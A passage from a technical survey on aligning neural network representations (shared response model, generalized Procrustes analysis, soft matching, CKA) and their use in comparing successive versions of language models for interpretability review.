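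The proposition guarantees that a solution exists, but the alternating fit could miss it, so Lu and colleagues ran a test where they knew the answer. They trained a small network on a toy classification task, recorded one hidden layer, and multiplied the activations by ten random orthogonal matrices to make ten artificial "networks". They fitted SRM on some of the inputs and used the rest to compare each network's own similarity matrix with one computed across networks. In the cross-network matrix, the entry for images 3 and 8 is the dot product of one network's activation for image 3 with another's for image 8. This matrix looked disordered before alignment and closely resembled the networks' own matrices afterwards. So SRM can recover rotations when the networks differ by nothing else, which is an easy case with no noise and nothing specific to any one network.

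For the main experiment they trained 40 networks on CIFAR10 and CIFAR100, two collections of small photographs sorted into 10 and 100 classes. On each collection they trained ten simple convolutional networks with three hidden layers and ten ResNet18 networks, which have 18 layers. They recorded activations on images the networks had not seen in training, fitted SRM on some of them and measured the variance explained on the others. At the last hidden layer of the simple networks, SRM explained 91% of the variance for CIFAR10 and 89% for CIFAR100. It explained less in the earlier layers and in ResNet18.

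The lower figures probably reflect real differences rather than a failure of the fit. Lu and colleagues also correlated the networks' similarity matrices, which requires no alignment, and found weaker correlations in the same places. The researchers suggest that early layers and larger models are less constrained in which representations they learn.

The 91% is harder to interpret. Lu and colleagues did not report SRM's score with the images shuffled between networks. If they scored new images as Chen and colleagues do, the shared response includes a tenth of each network's own activation, so ten unrelated networks would still score about 10%, and more if the mean activation had not been subtracted. That is far below 91%. A bigger concern is that the last hidden layer of a good classifier mostly separates the classes, and all ten networks learned the same classes. A rotation that aligned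 ten clusters of images could explain most of the variance without matching finer differences between images. Lu and colleagues attribute the agreement to the common images and objective.

These 2018 results come from small image classifiers, and each comparison was between networks with the same architecture. They make it plausible that a successor model's representations near the output are roughly a rotated version of the old model's, but they give less reason to expect this in the middle layers of a large model, where reviewers often look for features.

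### What the shared part leaves over

For model diffing, the interesting part of SRM is the residual, $E_i = X_i - W_iS$. Whatever the shared response does not explain in the new model may be specific to that model.

Chen and colleagues tried this on brains. Forty people listened to a 15-minute story that allowed two interpretations. Beforehand, half had received context that favoured one interpretation, and half had received context that favoured the other. The researchers used a classifier to predict each person's group from their scan. They fitted SRM to all 40 people and subtracted the shared response. They then fitted SRM separately to what remained for each group and kept only what the group's members had in common.

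| What the classifier received | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The full responses | 72% |
| Only the response shared by all (3 dimensions) | 54% |
| The remainder after subtracting those 3 dimensions | 70% |
| Only what each group shared, with nothing subtracted first | 72% |
| What each group shared, after subtracting 10 dimensions shared by all | 82% |

The shared response carried almost no information about the groups, as expected. But the remainder distinguished the groups no better than the full data did, because it still contained everything specific to each person. Only combining both steps helped. Chen and colleagues tuned the two dimensions, so some of the gain to 82% may come from that tuning.

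A developer with one old model and one new one can't take the second step, because each group has only one member. Differences caused by the random seed then can't be told apart from differences caused by the new training data. Training several copies of each version would separate the two, but this is practical for small fine-tunes and hardly so for a frontier model.

Chen and colleagues also repeated the procedure with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions of greatest variance in everyone's stacked data. Subtracting PCA's "shared" part soon brought the classifier down to chance, because that part included the difference between the groups. PCA can weight people unequally in a component, so a component can mostly reflect one group. SRM's orthonormal maps weight every person equally in each shared dimension, which offers some protection against this problem.

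The protection is incomplete when there are only two models. Suppose a feature has strength 1 in the old model and is absent from the new one. If $k$ leaves room, SRM can assign the feature to an idle direction in the new model and put the average, 0.5, into the shared response. This halves the squared error, so the fit favours it. The remainders are then +0.5 in the old model and −0.5 in the new one, and the feature wrongly appears to be shared. A feature with strength 2 in the old model and 1 in the new has an average of 1.5 and the same remainders. The remainders alone therefore cannot distinguish a feature that vanished from one that weakened. The projections $W_i^\top X_i$ can, because they are 1 and 0 in the first case and 2 and 1 in the second, so a reviewer should check them too.

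A smaller $k$ keeps more unique features out of the shared response, but it also pushes shared features into the remainder. Fitting SRM to the toy models A and B with $k = 1$ gives a shared response that captures the first input, where both models have strength 2, and misses the second. Each model then has a remainder of length 1 for the second input, although B is an exact rotation of A. In general, with two models, including a shared feature lowers the error four times as much as including an equally strong unique one. SRM therefore tends to pick up shared features first, but a strong unique feature can still displace a weak shared one.

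Some of the remainder comes from the form of the shared response model. If related activations lie along a straight line in the old version and a curve in the new one, no orthonormal map can match them, and the misfit looks like new content. Networks have little measurement noise, but fitting a map on too few inputs also produces errors. The choice of inputs also affects what counts as shared. Nastase, Liu and colleagues (*Leveraging shared connectivity to aggregate heterogeneous datasets into a common response space*, 2020) fitted a connectivity-based SRM to scans of 149 people who had listened to ten different stories, and the resulting space differed from the one given by any single story.

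The rare features that a compressed template can hide also barely affect the size of the remainder. A feature that is active on one input in 10,000, at the strength of a typical activation, accounts for about 0.01% of the total squared activation.

### Variants with an individual part

Some versions of SRM model the individual part directly instead of taking whatever is left. *Capturing Shared and Individual Information in fMRI Data*, by Turek, Ellis and colleagues, proposes robust SRM, which writes each data set as the sum of a shared part, an individual part and noise, and assumes that the individual part is zero almost everywhere. A script on notebook.community reproduces their synthetic experiment. It generates data for ten simulated people, with 100 voxels and 200 time points each, gives them a three-dimensional shared response, adds individual values to a random 5% of the entries, and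 fits both versions to the data.

The assumption suits some parts of a language model better than others. A feature in the residual stream usually lies along a direction that involves most of the units, so activating it changes a whole column of the table rather than a few scattered entries. In the hidden units of an MLP block, however, a change might be confined to a few neurons. *A novel subject-wise dictionary learning approach* lists several other fMRI methods that learn common and person-specific components together, which is closer to how a crosscoder works.

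### The axes of the shared space

It is tempting to treat each row of $S$ as a feature and label it, but these axes are as arbitrary as those of hyperalignment's template. For any $k \times k$ orthogonal matrix $Q$,

$$(W_iQ)(Q^\top S) = W_i S ,$$

so the extra rotation changes neither the fit nor the remainder.

In the toy example with $k = 2$, one solution has a shared response of (2, 0) for the first input and (0, 1) for the second, so each axis responds to one input. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees changes the responses to about (1.41, −1.41) and (0.71, 0.71), so both axes respond to both inputs. If the first input was in French and the second was a dangerous request, the first solution would seem to have a separate feature for each, and the second would seem to mix them, even though the two solutions are equally good.

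For the same reason, a label given to axis 7 in one fit doesn't carry over to the next. When Chen and colleagues compared their two *Sherlock* groups, they first had to rotate one group's shared response onto the other's. Software can choose the axes by convention. The *FastSRM* code on GitHub assumes that the rows of $S$ are uncorrelated, which fixes the axes up to order and sign as long as their variances differ. But this picks out directions of high variance, which need not coincide with features. To find features, a researcher has to add another assumption, such as the sparsity that SAEs use, or look for axes that have a special role in the network itself.

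### Whether to rotate at all

Individual neurons are the obvious candidates for such axes, but a rotation treats them as arbitrary. If one network has one neuron for French and one for danger, and a second network has two neurons that each respond to a mixture of both, SRM can count the networks as identical. Several studies from 2026 suggest that individual neurons are meaningful, contrary to what many interpretability researchers came to believe, so SRM may lose information by ignoring this difference.

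Cammarata (2026) estimates in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an informal essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, that roughly 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately. About 7% more have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% remain unexplained. Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis and says the figures depend on how one treats weak activations and what one counts as a single job. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) provide more controlled evidence in a companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. They switched off the weakest 92.2% of expert-neuron activations in a newer Qwen model, and its prediction error rose by only 2.9%. Given a written description of a neuron, another model could predict with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire in a passage, when the alternative was random text.

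Shone and Dunlap (2026), researchers at Anthropic, reached a similar view by looking at what neurons write into the residual stream. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, they found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron they describe is active for two seemingly unrelated things, a password-cracking tool and the author of a Gospel, but it promotes the word "John" in both cases.

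Other evidence suggests that large models may still be hard to read. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) reports a similar switching-off test on 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed on each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold. Even if every neuron has a clear function, a reviewer has far more of them to read in a large model.

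All of this concerns the hidden units of MLP blocks, where the nonlinear function acts on each unit separately. The residual stream has no such function, so in most designs one could rotate it and adjust the surrounding weights without changing what the model computes. It therefore seems right to allow rotations when matching residual streams and to try matching individual units inside MLP blocks.

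The neurons of a fine-tuned model are already matched to those of its base model. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap compare each neuron with its counterpart without any rotation, and report that this helps an auditor find behaviours that the fine-tuning had hidden.

A successor requires a search. Khosla (2023), in *Soft Matching Distance*, starts from the permutation that best pairs two networks' neurons by their responses to the same inputs, and extends it to networks of different sizes. Each neuron in one network may divide its weight among several in the other. If network A has $n$ neurons with responses $a_i$, and network B has $m$ with responses $b_j$, the squared distance is

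$$\min_{P \ge 0} \sum_{i,j} P_{ij}\,\|a_i - b_j\|^2, \qquad \sum_j P_{ij} = \tfrac{1}{n}, \quad \sum_i P_{ij} = \tfrac{1}{m}.$$

With equal sizes, this reduces to a one-to-one matching. In the toy example, A's first unit responds to the two inputs with (2, 0), as does B's second. A's second unit responds with (0, 1), and its partner in B responds with (0, −1). This reversed sign accounts for the entire squared difference of 4 listed for permutations in the opening section's table. A rotation removes the reversal and gives a perfect match.

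Researchers can also fit the rotation first and then check whether they needed it. The product $W_AW_B^\top$ maps B's units to A's, and the arbitrary $Q$ cancels. If the units correspond one to one, a full-width fit on enough varied inputs should give a matrix with a single large entry in each row. If each row has many moderate entries, the networks share a geometry but distribute it differently across their units.

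Differences in size make the second outcome likely. Cammarata trained image networks across a 300-fold range of sizes and found that a small one may have one neuron for cars in general where a large one has many neurons for specific kinds of car. Soft matching can divide the general neuron's weight among the specific ones, but their responses still differ, so the match is imperfect even though the larger network has lost nothing. The constraints also force every neuron to have a partner, even a truly new one, so only a large difference between its responses and its partner's marks it as a candidate for inspection.

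## A shared space for five language models by repeated rotation

Lu and colleagues compared only image networks that shared an architecture, which makes a common rotation more plausible. In *Five Architectures, One Shared Space*, Gabriel, Olawuyi and colleagues (2026) tried a harder case, aligning five small language models from different developers. Four of them (Qwen2.5-1.5B, Pythia-1.4B, SmolLM2-1.7B and OLMo-1B) are transformers, the standard design, in which each token can draw on any earlier token through attention. The fifth, Mamba-1.4B, is a state-space model, which has no attention and instead compresses everything it has read into a fixed-size memory. The researchers used generalized Procrustes analysis (GPA) to align the models' activations and did not change their weights.

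### From a text to a point in the common space

Gabriel and colleagues wrote 200 short texts in ten categories, such as facts, questions, emotional passages, source code and foreign-language text. They later wrote a second set of 200 to check the results. Most of the analysis leaves out code and foreign-language text, so each set has 160 texts. The procedure has four steps:

1. Run each text through each model and average the activations at one layer over all tokens. This gives one list of numbers per text, so it doesn't matter that the models split the text into different tokens.
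2. Subtract each model's mean and use PCA to keep only the 100 directions along which its activations vary most. The models differ in width (1,536 units for Qwen and 2,048 for the others), and this brings them all to the same number of dimensions.
3. Rotate the five resulting tables $X_m$ toward their shared average $G$:

$$\min_{R_1,\dots,R_5,\,G}\ \sum_{m=1}^{5}\|X_mR_m-G\|_F^2, \qquad R_m^\top R_m=I .$$

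4. Take a text that played no part in the fit, map one model's activation for it into the common space, and check whether the nearest point from another model, measured by angle, belongs to the same text.

Like hyperalignment, step 3 alternates between Procrustes rotations and averaging, but it continues until the error stops falling. It starts from the first model's table but then rotates every model's table toward the average, so no model is the reference.

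For step 4, the researchers fitted everything on 128 texts and tested on the other 32. They repeated this with different splits until every text had been in a test group. Guessing would succeed about 3% of the time. For comparison, they also fitted an ordinary least-squares map for each of the 20 ordered pairs of models.

| Layer and set of texts | Common space (GPA) | Pairwise linear maps |
|---|---|---|
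| Final layer, first set | 0.91 | 0.82 |
| Final layer, second set | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| Middle layers (25 to 75% of depth), first set | 0.26 to 0.40 | 0.56 to 0.67 |

At the final layer, every pair scored between 0.77 and 0.99 in the common space. Qwen and Mamba matched each other worst. But the best least-squares map, at 0.97, was between Mamba and SmolLM2, so Mamba was not hard to match in general.

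### Why a rotation wins at the end and loses in the middle

A linear map between two of these models has up to 2,048 × 2,048 free parameters, about 4.2 million, and there are only 128 texts to fit them on. The map can reproduce all 128 exactly and still be inaccurate on new ones. A rotation in 100 dimensions has 4,950 free parameters, so it is much less able to fit coincidences in those texts. But this only helps if the true relation between the models is close to a rotation.

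A rotation doesn't seem to be enough to match the transformers' middle layers to Mamba's. Gabriel and colleagues found that the top two directions hold 98 to 99.8% of the variance in the transformers' middle layers, but only 10 to 20% in Mamba's. A rotation can't turn one arrangement into the other because it keeps the amount of variance along each direction it moves.

Two models that both have a few dominant directions can still fail to match if those directions carry different information. Suppose every text is long or short (+1 or −1) and about sport or politics (+1 or −1), with all four combinations equally common. Model A represents a text as (10 × length, 0.1 × topic) and model B as (0.1 × length, 10 × topic). The Procrustes solution is to leave A as it is. A long text about sport is at (10, 0.1) in A and at (0.1, 10) in B, and the cosine between them is 0.02. Two of the three wrong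 texts have a cosine of 0, so a little noise can make one of them the closest match. A linear map can divide the first number by 100, multiply the second by 100, and match every text exactly.

The averaging in step 1 may have caused some of this trouble. In the middle layers of Qwen, Pythia and SmolLM2, the largest activation in every text was on the first token. If that activation is nearly the same for all texts, averaging over $T$ tokens adds a fixed vector divided by $T$, and the averages then differ mainly because the texts differ in length. Attention usually produces these large first-token activations, and Mamba has no attention, so this would also explain why Mamba lacks the two dominant directions. Gabriel and colleagues do not test this explanation. Leaving the first token out of the average would be an easy test, and the rotation might then do much better in the middle layers.

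The common space's better result at the final layer also calls for some caution, because the comparison changed two things at once. The common space used 100 principal components and allowed only rotations, while the least-squares maps used the full width and allowed any linear transformation. A least-squares map fitted within the same 100 components, or with a penalty on large weights, might have closed the gap. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) used a penalised linear map as its baseline and found that the rotation recovered 81 to 92% of that map's effect when the researchers used directions from one model to steer another's output.

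That paper also gives a reason why angles within a single model are not arbitrary. Most language models divide each activation by its length before reading from it, and this step is unaffected by rotating the activations but is disturbed by stretching some axes. This argument applies to each model on its own, so it does not guarantee that two separately trained models differ by a rotation.

Rotations do have an advantage in retrieval by angle. Zhou, Salhan and colleagues (*Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training*, 2026) matched sentences to their translations across models that had each learned a single language. Less constrained maps brought the activations closer together than a rotation did, but the search found the right translation more often with the rotation. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the fact that a rotation preserves the angles the search depends on.

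### Four results that did not hold up

Gabriel and colleagues report several of their own mistakes, most of which would be easy to repeat when comparing model versions.

They first tested whether categories of text that are similar in one model are also similar in the others, and found a correlation of 0.91. Code and foreign-language text had inflated it, because every model places them far from everything else. Without them, the correlation fell to 0.81. When the researchers shuffled the category labels separately within each model, the correlation still averaged 0.63, since even random groups of texts differ in features such as word length and rarity, which all the models represent. The real correlation exceeded only about 95% of the shuffled ones.

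They then compared individual texts instead of categories. At the final layer, distances between texts correlated at about 0.65 across models, compared with roughly zero after shuffling. A given text had the same closest match in two models 32% of the time in the first set and 41% in the second, compared with 0.6% by chance. These results justified building the common space.

Agreement was even higher at the embedding layer, where the model has only looked up a vector for each token. The correlation there was at least 0.90, and GPA retrieved the right text 99% of the time. But two texts with many words in common get similar average vectors in any model, so agreement at this layer isn't evidence that the models process text alike.

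The third misleading result was a plateau in accuracy that reflected the number of texts, not the number of dimensions the models share. Accuracy rose as the researchers kept more principal components and levelled off at 200. But 128 centred texts span at most 127 dimensions, so any further components were empty. The number of shared dimensions remains unknown.

A question's position in the common space seemed to predict whether Pythia would answer it correctly. For 90% of questions, the nearest neighbour had the same outcome (right or wrong), compared with 50% expected by chance. But Pythia had failed all 24 arithmetic questions and answered 21 of the 24 factual ones correctly, so the space could predict most outcomes just by separating arithmetic from factual questions. Among the factual questions alone, the figure was 83%, not significantly different from the 77% expected by chance. With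 only three wrong answers in that group, the test could easily have missed a real but weak signal. Similarly, a direction that seems to track deception could instead be tracking topic if all the deceptive examples are about one topic.

A good match in the common space is also weak evidence that a model works. The OLMo checkpoint scored 0% on all four question-answering tasks and gave nearly the same irrelevant reply to every question, but its final-layer activations still matched those of the other models at least 77% of the time.

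### The collapse on mathematical notation

Gabriel and colleagues tested how far the space generalises by fitting it on the eight prose categories and applying it to new kinds of text, with ten examples of each. The task was to pick the right text out of ten, so chance accuracy was 10%.

| Kind of text | Retrieval accuracy |
|---|---|
| Commands | 0.90 |
| Bare lists | 0.90 |
| Ordinary prose with many numbers | 0.81 |
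| Mathematical expressions | 0.30 |
| Notation with many symbols and fewer numerals | 0.24 |

The symbols in mathematics seem to cause the failure. Novelty alone doesn't explain it, because commands and lists were as new to the fit as mathematics was, and numbers don't explain it either. With ten texts per type, the boundary can be located only roughly.

Haxby and colleagues had a similar failure when they fitted rotations on a few categories of pictures, and more varied data seems to solve the problem here too. When Gabriel and colleagues added code and foreign-language text to the fit, accuracy on held-out examples of those categories rose from 0.45 to 0.84, while accuracy on the original eight categories fell from 0.92 to 0.90. A developer who fits the map only on ordinary prose could wrongly conclude that a new model represents mathematics differently when the error is in the map.

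### Keeping chained maps consistent

With three or more models, rotations fitted separately to each pair can also be inconsistent with one another. Suppose models A, B and C have two dimensions each, and the best rotations are 90 degrees from A to B, 30 degrees from B to C and 110 degrees from A to C. Going from A to C through B gives 120 degrees, 10 more than the direct rotation. This happens because each rotation is fitted to the noise and peculiarities of its own pair, with no requirement that the three agree. Such errors can build up if a developer chains maps from version 1 to version 2, then to version 3 and so on.

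Achara, Gaintseva and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-way Representation Alignment*, use GPA to prevent this. As in hyperalignment, each model gets one rotation into the common space, and the map from A to C is $R_AR_C^\top$. Going through B gives the same answer, because the middle rotations cancel:

$$(R_AR_B^\top)(R_BR_C^\top)=R_AR_C^\top .$$

In the toy example, spreading the disagreement evenly gives about 86.7, 26.7 and 113.3 degrees, which now add up. Spreading it this way guarantees that the maps are consistent, but they can still be wrong. If 110 degrees was correct for A to C, the compromise made that map slightly worse. Achara and colleagues do not measure how much separately fitted maps disagree in practice.

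When the direct matches are already good, GPA is only slightly more accurate than separate pairwise rotations. On matching translated sentences across encoders for ten languages, GPA scored 0.433 and the pairwise rotations scored 0.430. This suggests that pooling five models contributed little to the final-layer result of Gabriel and colleagues, and that reducing the dimensions and restricting the maps accounted for most of that result.

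Pooling seems to help more when a direct match is poor. Achara and colleagues weakened the match between two image models by replacing 85% of the photographs with edge drawings. As they added models trained on ordinary photographs to the common space, the match between the first two improved steadily.

As with the shared response model, adding a new model takes only one more Procrustes fit. Achara and colleagues started with ten image models and added ten more this way, one at a time. To test the maps, they trained a simple classifier on one model's activations and applied it to another's. Accuracy was on average 0.002 lower than when they refitted the whole space after each addition.

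Keeping the coordinates fixed makes it easier to follow old features through a series of releases, but not to find new ones. If only the latest model has a feature, the old average contains nothing to match it to, so the fit assigns it whatever direction in the common space the other features leave unused.

### Stitching and retrieval need different maps

On translated sentences, generalized canonical correlation analysis (GCCA) performed better than the best rotations, raising retrieval from 0.433 to 0.487 in the ten-language test. GCCA first rescales each model's activations so that every direction it keeps has the same variance, then picks the combinations of directions that correlate best across models. A low-variance direction can therefore count as much as a high-variance one, and directions that correlate poorly across models can drop out.

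GCCA's success does not contradict the results of Gabriel and colleagues, whose least-squares maps performed worse than a rotation. Those maps had no way to filter out disagreement and were fitted on very little text.

Stitching feeds one model's activations into another, and the receiving model needs the right strength along every direction, including those that correlate poorly across models. A rotation preserves all the strengths, whereas GCCA changes some of them and may discard some directions. The argument is convincing, but Achara and colleagues ran GCCA only on retrieval and clustering, so they have not shown that it harms stitching. Their stitching test was also undemanding, because they moved a classifier between models and never ran the rest of the receiving network.

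They also propose a hybrid, which fits GPA first and then trains a small nonlinear network to nudge each point toward the average of all the models. The hybrid gave the best retrieval score, 0.503, but it looks like a bad choice for comparing versions because it pulls the models together where they differ. When the researchers grouped short user requests by intent, the hybrid raised the clustering score from 0.198 to 0.300, while GPA left it at 0.198 because a rotation can't change it. Some of the structure in the hybrid's space therefore comes from the network's correction rather than from the individual models.

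### Successive versions of one model

No arXiv preprint seems to apply GPA, hyperalignment or the shared response model to successive checkpoints or releases of one language model. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) comes closest, using a single rotation to compare two checkpoints from one training run of Pythia-70m, a model with 70 million parameters. The checkpoints are from step 3,000 and the final step, 143,000.

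A sparse autoencoder (SAE) trained on layer 3 of one checkpoint reconstructed that checkpoint's activations with an explained variance of 0.91. On the other checkpoint, the explained variance was −0.86, which is worse than always guessing the mean. A Procrustes rotation raised it to 0.73.

The size of the rotation is informative as well. For a layer of width $d$,

$$\|R-I\|_F^2=2d-2\,\mathrm{tr}(R).$$

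McCann reports a distance of 16.81 for $d=512$, so the diagonal entries of $R$ average 0.72, equivalent to turning each axis by about 44 degrees. Between models trained from different seeds, the distance was 32.0, or about 90 degrees. So even within one training run, subtracting activations unit by unit can give badly wrong results if the checkpoints are far enough apart. A short fine-tune should cause much less drift.

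Even when a rotation restores an SAE's reconstruction, the features may not match. In a toy model that McCann trained to check brackets, SAEs explained 94 to 98% of the variance of random noise with the same mean and covariance as the real activations, so an SAE can apparently reconstruct activations well even if its latents mean nothing. Between Pythia models trained from different seeds, a rotation raised explained variance to 85–99%, but the activity of individual latents correlated at only 0.25 to 0.44 on average.

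Ignoring the drift can produce spurious differences. Sawmya, Adler and Shavit (2025), in *The Birth of Knowledge*, rotated nine smaller Pythia models into the space of the 12-billion-parameter one. But they applied an SAE from that model's final checkpoint to its earlier checkpoints, apparently without rotating them. The share of labelled concepts that were active fell by 32 percentage points between steps 20,000 and 30,000, then rose by 56 points over the next 10,000 steps. They suggest that the features may have reorganised or that training was briefly less effective. If the features mostly rotated, the model may have kept the concepts throughout.

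In *When Embedding Models Meet*, Maystre, Ortega Gonzalez and colleagues (2025) aligned successive versions of a movie recommender rather than a language model. They retrained it once a month for four months, each time on the latest six months of ratings, and rotated each later version onto the first. Of the alignment methods they tried, rotation was best at identifying the same movies as similar across versions. For predicting genres, it worked better than a linear map but less well than methods that kept the versions compatible during training.

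They also extend the proposition that Lu and colleagues proved for two networks with identical similarity matrices. If the dot products between inputs differ by a root-mean-square error of at most $\delta$, then after the best rotation the mean squared distance between matched points is at most

$$\sqrt{2D}\,\delta ,$$

where $D$ is the number of dimensions. No better bound is possible in general, but it is a weak guarantee for wide layers. Two unrelated activations of length 1 are typically at a squared distance of 2. With 4,096 dimensions, the bound drops below that only if $\delta$ is under about 0.02. With 100 dimensions, 0.14 is enough.

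Mathematically, GPA could also be run on a series of releases. Lin, Kriegeskorte and colleagues (2019) did something similar in *Visualizing Representational Dynamics with Multidimensional Scaling Alignment*, using recordings from monkeys looking at pictures. They treated successive moments as separate tables and rotated them all toward a common average. They did not rescale the tables, because changes in size show the responses spreading apart or drawing together. It would make sense not to rescale the tables for model versions either.

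The most useful output for a reviewer might be a list of the inputs on which a new version differs from the rest. Hosseini, Cheung and colleagues (2026), in *Modulating Cross-Modal Convergence with Single-Stimulus, Intra-Modal Dispersion*, measured how far the rotated activations of four image models were from their shared average on each of 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia. They then built the average from three models and found that differences among those three partly predicted the fourth model's distance from the average, with correlations of 0.21 to 0.43. Some inputs are therefore hard to match across models in general, and a reviewer would want to allow for that before attributing a difference to the new version.

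## CKA: a similarity score that gives no map

The methods so far fit a map between models and then test it. Centered kernel alignment (CKA) compares how two models arrange the same inputs without fitting one. It returns a single number from 0 to 1 and works for layers of different widths. Kornblith and colleagues proposed it for neural networks in 2019, and it soon became the field's usual similarity score.

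### Computing the score

Let $X$ and $Y$ hold two models' activations, with a row for each input and a column for each unit, after subtracting each column's mean. Linear CKA, the common version, is

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\|Y^\top X\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F\,\|Y^\top Y\|_F}.$$

The numerator sums the squared dot products between every unit of one model and every unit of the other. It also equals the sum of the products of matching entries in the two models' similarity matrices, $XX^\top$ and $YY^\top$. CKA is therefore the cosine of the angle between these matrices, each treated as one long vector.

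Suppose an old model with two units receives four texts: a long one about sport, a long one about politics, a short one about sport and a short one about politics. Its first unit tracks length at strength 2 and its second tracks topic at strength 1:

$$X=\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\2&-1\\-2&1\\-2&-1\end{pmatrix},\qquad X^\top X=\begin{pmatrix}16&0\\0&4\end{pmatrix}.$$

A new version rotates these activations by 90 degrees, so the first text moves from (2, 1) to (−1, 2). The nonzero entries of $Y^\top X$ are −4 and 16, and their squares add up to 272. Both norms in the denominator are $\sqrt{272}$, so CKA is 1. CKA is also 1 for any other rotation $R$, because $(XR)(XR)^\top = XRR^\top X^\top = XX^\top$. Tripling every activation multiplies the similarity matrix by 9, which also leaves the angle between the two similarity matrices unchanged.

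Other changes do lower the score. The table also gives the squared Procrustes distance, which is the squared difference that remains after scaling each table of activations to a total squared length of 1 and applying the best rotation. It ranges from 0, for a perfect match, to 2.

| What the new version does | CKA | Squared Procrustes distance |
|---|---|---|
| Rotates everything, or triples it | 1 | 0 |
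| Strengthens topic by 10% | 0.999 | 0.002 |
| Doubles topic | 0.86 | 0.10 |
| Loses topic | 0.97 | 0.21 |
| Keeps both and gains a third feature at strength 1 | 0.97 | 0.17 |
| Keeps both and gains a third feature at strength 4 | 0.25 | 1.02 |

Doubling a unit, which is an invertible linear map, changes the CKA score, although *POUR* (2025), a paper on making models unlearn data, proves that mild uneven stretching barely changes it. Oddly, doubling the topic unit lowers the score more than removing it does.

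The table also shows why a score of 0.97 or 0.95 can't be used to identify which feature changed. One version lost a feature and another gained one, yet their scores agree to two decimal places. The score also doesn't specify a direction in either model. When the score is exactly 1, the proposition of Lu and colleagues guarantees that a rotation and a single rescaling relate the two models' centered activations, but finding that rotation still requires a Procrustes fit.

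### The layer test of 2019

Much of CKA's popularity comes from a simple test. Kornblith and colleagues trained ten image classifiers with the same ten-layer design from different random starts. For each layer of one network, they picked the most similar layer of another and counted the match as correct if both layers were at the same depth. They left out the output layer, so a random guess among the other nine would be right about 11% of the time.

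Most of the rival measures were versions of canonical correlation analysis (CCA). SVCCA discards low-variance directions before applying CCA, and projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA) gives more weight to directions that account for more of the layer's activity.

| Measure | Correct layer found |
|---|---|
| CCA, mean correlation | 1.4% |
| CCA, mean squared correlation | 10.6% |
| SVCCA, two versions | 9.9% and 15.1% |
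| PWCCA | 11.1% |
| Linear regression | 45.4% |
| Linear CKA | 99.3% |

The difference comes from the weighting. Ordinary CCA weights every direction equally, whereas CKA weights each pair of principal directions (one from each network) by the product of their variances. This favours the high-variance directions, on which separately trained networks tend to agree.

The gap largely closed on transformers, where all the measures matched the 12 sublayers of separately trained encoders reasonably well and one CCA measure was among the best. The test also checks only whether a measure finds agreement between networks that should match. A score that ignored everything except a few large directions could easily pass, and the study suggests that CKA comes close to this. In the layer before the output, the networks shared only about ten dimensions, the same as the number of classes.

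### Whether the score follows behaviour

Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) argue in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* that a good similarity measure should ignore changes that don't affect what a network can do and respond to changes that do.

They took the last layer of BERT, an early language model, and deleted its principal components one by one, starting with the smallest. They counted a change as detectable once the distance from the original layer exceeded the distance between two BERTs trained from different random seeds. They also trained a simple classifier to predict a sentence's sentiment from the remaining components. Its accuracy started at 80%, compared with 50% for guessing.

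CKA did not reach its detection threshold until 97% of the components had been removed and accuracy had fallen to 63%. Procrustes distance reached its threshold with about 85% of components removed and accuracy at about 70%, and PWCCA with about 55% removed and accuracy at about 75%. But PWCCA is too sensitive in another comparison, where it scored layer 7 of one BERT as less similar to layer 7 of another BERT than to every other layer in its own network.

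The researchers then turned both concerns into benchmarks. For each one, they took the most accurate representation as a reference and tested whether representations further from it also differed more from it in accuracy. The table gives the rank correlations for language models, where 1 is perfect.

| What varied, and the accuracy measured | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed and layer; sentiment | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
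| Seed and deleted components; sentiment | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Fine-tuning seed; misleading sentence pairs | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds; antonyms | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds; numbers | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.03 |

CKA is best at telling layers apart and clearly worse at the next two tasks. The third row, the closest to comparing model versions, covers 100 copies of BERT with the same starting weights and training data. They did about equally well on ordinary test sentences, but their accuracy ranged from 0 to nearly 60% on sentence pairs where shared words suggest a wrong answer. Procrustes distance always scored close to the best measure, which is why Ding and colleagues favour it. But its average score is only slightly higher than CKA's (0.58 against 0.56), and no measure did well on the last two rows. In their image tests, CKA and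 Procrustes did equally well.

The deletion result seems solid. *Normalized Space Alignment* (2024) repeated the test on an image network, and CKA needed 99% of components deleted, compared with 96% and 90% for two newer measures. The toy example shows why. Let $s_i$ be the singular values of $Y^\top X$, which the Procrustes solution also uses. CKA depends on the sum of their squares and Procrustes distance on their plain sum, so small directions count for much less in CKA. If a model has one main direction and a second with a hundredth of its variance, deleting the second lowers CKA by about 0.00005, so a small, dangerous feature could appear or vanish with almost no change in the score.

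A newer comparison suggests that the choice of inputs can matter more than the choice of measure. Such studies usually lack an independent record of how the inputs ought to be arranged. Khaous and Wisniewski (2026), in *A Better Metric Will Not Save You*, had one because they used vowels, whose acoustic layout can be computed from the sound wave. They tested 27 representations in 15 languages. Trained speech models matched the acoustic layout better than simple spectral features did, by about 0.05 on a correlation score. Changing which vowels were compared, but not how many, moved that gap by 0.146 on average. CKA, Procrustes and the correlation score all gave the same direction and roughly the same size for the gap. The study tests agreement with acoustics rather than behaviour, so it doesn't update the ranking by Ding and colleagues, but it does mean a reviewer should probably worry about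 the choice of text before the choice of score.

### Moving the score without changing the network

CKA can also fall when nothing important has changed. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, compared a set of activations with a copy in which they had moved some of the points a long way in one direction. If a fraction $\rho$ of the points stays put, the score tends to

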